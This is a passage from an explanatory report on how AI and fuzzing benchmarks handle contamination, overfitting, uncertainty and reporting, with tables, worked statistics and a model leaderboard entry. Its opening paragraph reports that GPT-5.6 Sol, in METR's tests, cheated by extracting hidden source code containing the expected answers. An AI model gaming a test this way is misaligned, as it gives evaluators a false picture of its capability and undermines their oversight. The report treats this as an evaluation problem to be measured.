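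In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if such cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. An estimate that depends this strongly on a few attempts is also sensitive to any cheating that the evaluator failed to notice.

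Comparing an agent's scores with and without internet access would show how much that access affects its results on an ordinary benchmark. Geeky Gadgets, a technology site, reports that Opus 4.8 scored 14% lower on a coding benchmark under stricter conditions, which included limits on internet access and on each project's history. The report is second-hand and doesn't give the number of runs, so the figure is only a rough indication. Restricting access can also remove legitimate help, such as documentation that a programmer would consult. To separate the effect of losing this help from the effect of losing access to answers, an evaluator has to read the records of what the agent looked up.

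The same article reports that Qwen 2.5's score on SST-2 fell from 90% to between 30% and 40% once contamination was accounted for. SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, so guessing would score about 50%. Losing memorised answers can't push a model that far below chance, so something else in the test must have changed.

### Private, new and rotating items

Keeping items private prevents developers from training on them by accident, but secrecy is hard to maintain. To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally sends the items to the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues note that companies hosting their own models on Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt that the site sends them. Unless an agreement prevents the developer from keeping or using the items, they may no longer be private after the first test. Even if the items stay secret, adaptive overfitting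 is possible when the developer can submit many candidate models and see each score.

Keeping a benchmark private also makes its faults harder to find. Outside researchers could discover weak tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the items and run the tests. With a private benchmark, readers have to trust the organiser's marking. An organiser can reduce this problem by publishing a random sample of the items, letting independent auditors inspect the rest, and releasing all of them when the benchmark is retired.

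Items written after a model's training ended cannot be in its training data, and they are safe to publish afterwards. Their weakness is comparability, since a lower score may only mean that the new items are harder. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator can include an older model that finished training before the original items became public:

| Model | Original items | New items | Drop |
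|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, trained before the original items appeared | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Newer model, trained afterwards | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

In this invented example, the older model's drop of 8 points estimates the difference in difficulty, and the newer model's additional drop of 7 points suggests contamination or adaptive overfitting. With 500 items in each set, Wang's formula gives the 7 points a standard error of about 2.9, so the 95% interval runs from 1 to 13 points. The calculation assumes that, without contamination or overfitting, harder items would lower both models' scores by the same amount. For items taken from public projects, such as those in SWE-bench, the evaluator also has to check the date of the fix as well as the benchmark's release date.

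A rotating benchmark replaces some or all of its items at regular intervals. Old results then can't be compared with new ones unless the organiser reruns earlier models on the new items or keeps some items in common. Common items link the versions but are the most exposed to training and repeated use, and the organiser can't rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn. Chatbot Arena, where users supply new prompts every day, has a related problem. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of its 243 public models had, without an announcement, almost stopped appearing in comparisons, so their scores depend on older prompts and opponents.

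The most direct way to deal with adaptive overfitting is to separate validation items from test items. Developers may use the validation items as often as they like, while the organiser uses the test items only for final results, as Kaggle does. Splitting the items makes the final score less precise. If the organiser sets aside half of a 500-item benchmark for validation, the standard error of a 70% score rises from 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points. Reusing the test items for each new release also gradually turns them into another validation set, so the organiser has to limit submissions or eventually replace the items.

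The split between validation and test sets must also keep related items together. *BAITBENCH* cites a survey that found that one of the most frequent kinds of leakage is having samples from a common source in both sets. If half of the Django tasks in a coding benchmark are used for validation and half for testing, a developer can tune an agent to Django and raise its score on both. Putting each project entirely in one set prevents this, but SWE-bench Verified has only 12 projects, so the test score would depend heavily on which ones the organiser held back.

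## What published evaluations report about uncertainty

To judge a published score, readers need to know how many items and runs it is based on, what setup produced it and how many candidates the developer tried. Several groups of researchers have counted how often published evaluations, first of fuzzers and later of AI models, include this information.

### Fuzzing papers before and after 2018

Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers from 2012 to 2018 that proposed improvements to fuzzing. They started from ten influential papers at leading security conferences and followed citations to and from them. All 32 evaluations lacked something important. Nearly three fifths of the papers seemed to compare single runs, 11 used time limits of less than 5 or 6 hours, and only about a quarter counted bugs directly. The original evaluation of AFLFast repeated each experiment eight times but did not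 report how much the results varied between repeats.

The review recommended repeating runs, using statistical tests, trying several starting inputs, letting each run last at least 24 hours, and counting real bugs. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) checked whether later researchers followed these guidelines. They collected 289 fuzzing papers published at seven leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, drew 150 at random and read their evaluations in detail.

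| Shortcoming | Share of the 150 papers |
|---|---|
| No measure of effect size | 88% |
| No section on threats to validity | 80% |
| No measure of uncertainty, such as a standard deviation | 73% |
| No statistical test | 63% |
| Fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment | 55% |
| Starting inputs not disclosed | 50% |
| Number of processor cores not stated | 25% |

The share of papers without a statistical test has a 95% interval of only about 5 percentage points either way, because the 150 papers are a random sample of the 289. Some papers that did use a test had too few runs for it to be much use. In the sample, 15% of papers applied the Mann–Whitney test to five runs or fewer, and the test can never find a significant difference with three runs per fuzzer.

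Some habits improved. Of the 150 papers, 56% included at least one 24-hour experiment and 71% used bugs found as a measure. Of all 289 papers, 74% came with published code. The two reviews selected their papers differently, and nobody knows what would have happened without the guidelines. Still, researchers seem to have adopted the specific 24-hour rule more readily than the vaguer one about runs. Klees and colleagues had used 30 runs but recommended only "a sufficient number of trials", which later authors took to mean anything from three to 20.

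Targets varied as much from paper to paper as before. The 150 papers used 753 different programs, and 76% of these appeared in only one paper each.

Many authors cite CVEs, public identification numbers for security vulnerabilities, as evidence that their fuzzer finds real bugs. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs from 35 randomly chosen papers. The software's developers had acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%, and 11% were invalid, for instance because they duplicated an earlier report. Most of the rest were not yet public. Readers who treat every CVE as a confirmed bug may therefore considerably overestimate a fuzzer's success.

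### Eight attempts to reproduce a result

Schloegel and colleagues also examined eight papers more closely and could not fully confirm the claims of any of them.

| Fuzzer | What the check found |
|---|---|
| MemLock (2020) | On one program, it found the claimed crashes only under an artificially low memory limit that the paper did not mention. |
| SoFi (2021) | Developers of current browser engines had rejected all seven vulnerabilities it claimed to have found there. |
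| DARWIN (2023) | It had the highest median coverage on 4 of 18 programs, not 15 of 19. |
| FuzzJIT (2023) | It covered 2% to 12% less code than its rival Fuzzilli, not 16% to 33% more. |
| EcoFuzz (2020) | It had found more "paths" than its rivals, but it usually covered less code. |
| PolyFuzz (2023) | For one target, its published starting inputs covered almost four times as much code as those for a rival. Its developers say that all fuzzers had the same inputs. |
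| Firm-AFL (2019) | Files and instructions were missing, and only part of one experiment could be repeated. |
| FishFuzz (2023) | Its 8.4% lead in coverage on one program shrank to 1.7% without code that only FishFuzz could track. |

These eight papers caught the researchers' attention during the survey, so they illustrate how varied such problems can be but not how common they are. Error bars would have revealed few of these problems.

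The fuzzer DARWIN uses an evolutionary algorithm to learn during a run which ways of mutating an input to prefer. The paper introducing it won an award at a leading security conference. Schloegel and colleagues compared DARWIN with AFL and another fuzzer, MOpt, for 24 hours instead of the original six, using the settings that DARWIN's developers recommended. DARWIN still ranked first overall, but its lead was smaller and less consistent than the paper had reported. The results after six hours did not match the paper either. MOpt did much better than in the original comparison, where a programming error may have restricted its mutations.

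The researchers then built a control, a copy of DARWIN that changed its preferences at random instead of learning them. They found no significant difference between the two. DARWIN's lead over AFL is therefore not evidence that the evolutionary algorithm helps, though the algorithm may still contribute something. More runs of the original comparison could not have shown whether it does, because AFL and MOpt both differ from DARWIN in other ways too.

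### Benchmark papers for language models

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Only 16.0% of the papers, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They selected the papers from 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini cut them to 522. 29 experts then read these and kept the 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark measures, how its makers chose the items and how they scored the answers.

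The reviewers' judgements also contain errors. Two reviewers read a random 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, this corresponds to agreeing on about 76% of papers. The average covers 30 questions, many harder to answer than whether a paper contains a statistical test. Even if reviewers overlooked the statistical test in one of every five papers that had one, the true share of papers with a test would be only 20%.

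Fuzzing papers used a statistical test more often (37%), but the two figures describe different kinds of paper, so they don't show that fuzzing researchers are more careful. Researchers who introduce a new fuzzer usually claim that it beats a rival and need evidence for that, whereas researchers who introduce a new benchmark may present model scores mainly to show that the benchmark works. Those scores still end up in rankings, and readers who compare models then have to estimate the uncertainty themselves.

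### Risk and probability in safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks need clear statistics even more, because readers may treat a failure rate as the risk of using a model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passes or fails. Their makers typically report this share without a confidence interval, and some call it a probability of unsafe behaviour. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less serious harm, and only 14 of those justify the distinction. The reviewers classified the benchmarks by hand, so they describe their exact counts as indicative.

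Of the benchmark papers, 94% acknowledge uncertainty in some form, but usually as a general warning that results may vary. Readers can't tell from such a warning whether a reported failure rate of 2% could really be 1% or 10%. Papers that do more mostly check whether human or model judges agree. Few repeat the test or vary the prompts.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" and reserving "probability" for estimates that take real use into account. As a first step, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are among real users:

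estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

The table applies this formula to their figures for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

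The refusal rates differ by at most 17 points, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. The last column is a recalculation. The paper gives about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, but these figures do not follow from its formula and reverse the order of the two categories. Readers can notice this only because the paper also publishes the inputs to the calculation.

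The formula treats every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and it assumes that real users' requests resemble those in the benchmark. Its results can also reflect a model's popularity more than its behavior. In the paper's own test of conversations with teenagers about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases. The estimated harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is still about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because the paper assumes that 59% of the teenagers use ChatGPT and 3% use Claude. The estimate would help a public health agency decide where to act first, but it is of little use for judging which model is safer for one teenager.

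The estimate of 14 has no interval, although several of its inputs are uncertain. For instance, a language model marked all the answers, and it agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of a sample of 30 (95% Wilson interval 59% to 88%).

### Developers' own reports

Companies usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the model and the company's own tests. The reviews by Bean and by Yu, Engelmann and their colleagues cover papers about benchmarks, so their percentages do not apply to system cards. Ulurmak and Kurban used system cards and other public evidence in an exploratory comparison of ten models. They note that organisations differ in their test procedures, the attackers they consider, the number of attempts they allow, their judges and how they report results. They accept a system card as authoritative on the procedure a company says it followed, but not as independent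 evidence that one model is safer than another.

Two equally vulnerable models can look very different if their evaluations allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose two models each comply with 5% of jailbreak attempts. One company allows one attempt per request and reports a success rate of 5%. The other allows ten attempts per request and counts the attack as successful if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, it will report 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A reader who does not know the number of attempts would conclude that the second model is eight times as vulnerable.

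Companies also need to report the number of items and runs behind each capability score, since these numbers have differed between companies even on SWE-bench Verified. Readers can use them to estimate the score's random error, but not to tell how many versions of a model, prompt or scaffold a company tried. Companies need to report that number separately, because choosing the best of several versions inflates the score.

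### What current guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests with a section on analysing and reporting results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, built on the draft with advice for independent evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026). The table compares this advice with the checklist by Bean and colleagues and the revised fuzzing guidelines by Schloegel and colleagues.

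| Topic | International Network | Bean and colleagues | Schloegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Use a power analysis where possible | Report the number and justify its power | Choose a representative set of programs |
| Number of runs | Several per item, as the budget allows | No number given | At least ten, or as many as a power analysis requires |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors or intervals | Estimates for all main scores | Statistical tests, effect sizes and intervals |
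| Setup | Record model version, provider, settings, prompts and code version | Check whether the answer format affects scores | Report versions, hardware, time limits and starting inputs |
| Overfitting | Use separate items for tuning and for the final score | Hold back some items and test for contamination | Use established benchmarks and baselines that isolate the new technique |

All three call for uncertainty estimates but differ on how to get them. The minimum of ten runs suits fuzzing better than language-model tests, because a fuzzing run on a program often yields a single number, while one run of a language-model test yields a score for every item.

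Schloegel and colleagues prefer permutation tests and the bootstrap, which do not assume a normal distribution. But a permutation test can't find a significant difference with only three runs per system, so changing the test does not make up for too few runs. Bowyer and Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals are often too narrow for small AI benchmarks. Keller and colleagues recommend an explicit statistical model instead, but readers then need to know its assumptions.

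Another difference is in what counts as a fair comparison. Schloegel and colleagues want every fuzzer to have access to the same computing resources and starting inputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science requires all models to be marked the same way but allows different prompts and settings if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Both approaches can be fair, as the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses show, but evaluators have to report which one they used.

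The network's advice on overfitting can conflict with its advice on precision. It suggests using 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings, and keeping 20–30% for the final score. With a 500-item benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 items for the final score, which raises the standard error of a 70% score from 2.0 percentage points to between 3.7 and 4.6. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. If 100 items are enough for tuning, the evaluator can keep the other 400 for the final score.

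The network also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and why. In its glossary, it recommends preregistration, which means writing down and approving the planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, before testing the model. A published plan would let readers see whether the headline result comes from a planned comparison or from one the evaluator chose after seeing that it turned out well.

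### Cost and readability

The most common practical objection to better reporting is that it takes too many resources. The network says that independent evaluators often have limited resources, but it does not say which steps they should prioritize. On average, a fuzzing paper in the sample compares its fuzzer with 3.2 others on 8.9 programs. Ten 24-hour runs of each fuzzer on each program would take about 9,000 processor-hours, or about a week on a 52-core server like one that Schloegel and colleagues used. Three runs would take about two days. The difference of about five days is noticeable but small compared with the time needed to develop a new fuzzer.

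Repeated runs of a large AI model can be expensive, but evaluators can supply much of the missing information without them. They can calculate a standard error from the item-by-item marks of a single run, and publishing those marks lets others make paired comparisons. They can also list the settings and the number of versions tried. If the budget allows only one run, they can say so, and readers will know that variation between runs was not measured directly.

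Readability is a more serious concern, because a table of 20 models and ten benchmarks would contain 200 intervals, and readers often misjudge whether overlapping intervals indicate a real difference. A developer can keep the table simple by rounding scores to whole points and adding a note for each benchmark, such as "differences of less than 4 points may be due to chance". For the headline comparison, the report can give the difference between the two models with its interval. The remaining details can go into an appendix or data file.

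An interval can also make a flawed result look more trustworthy than it is. The developer can reduce this risk by stating what the interval covers (for example, "variation between runs on these items only") and listing known faults that it doesn't cover.

### A result that readers can judge

To judge a benchmark result, a reader needs at least the following facts:

- which tasks the result is meant to represent;
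- the number of items, where they come from and any that the evaluator left out;
- the number of runs, and how the evaluator combined them;
- the model version and the setup, including any judge;
- an interval, and which sources of variation it covers;
- for a comparison, the other system's result in the same setup;
- the number of models, prompts and setups tried;
- known faults in the marking, and signs of contamination.

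A typical leaderboard entry might read "DeepSWE-preview: 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified". The experiments by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, together with OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, provide enough information for a fuller version:

DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, averaged over ten runs in R2E-Gym, the scaffold in which it was trained. The 95% interval is about ±1 point for these tasks and about ±3 points when generalizing to similar ones. Devstral-2 solved 34.9% in the same scaffold, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a minimal scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% and Devstral-2 solved 63.5%. The evaluation covered twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature. Most of the tasks are short repairs to well-known Python projects. At least 16% have faulty tests or descriptions, and some of the solutions may have been in the models'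 training data. A linked file lists the model versions, prompts, temperatures, limits and the result of every run on every task.
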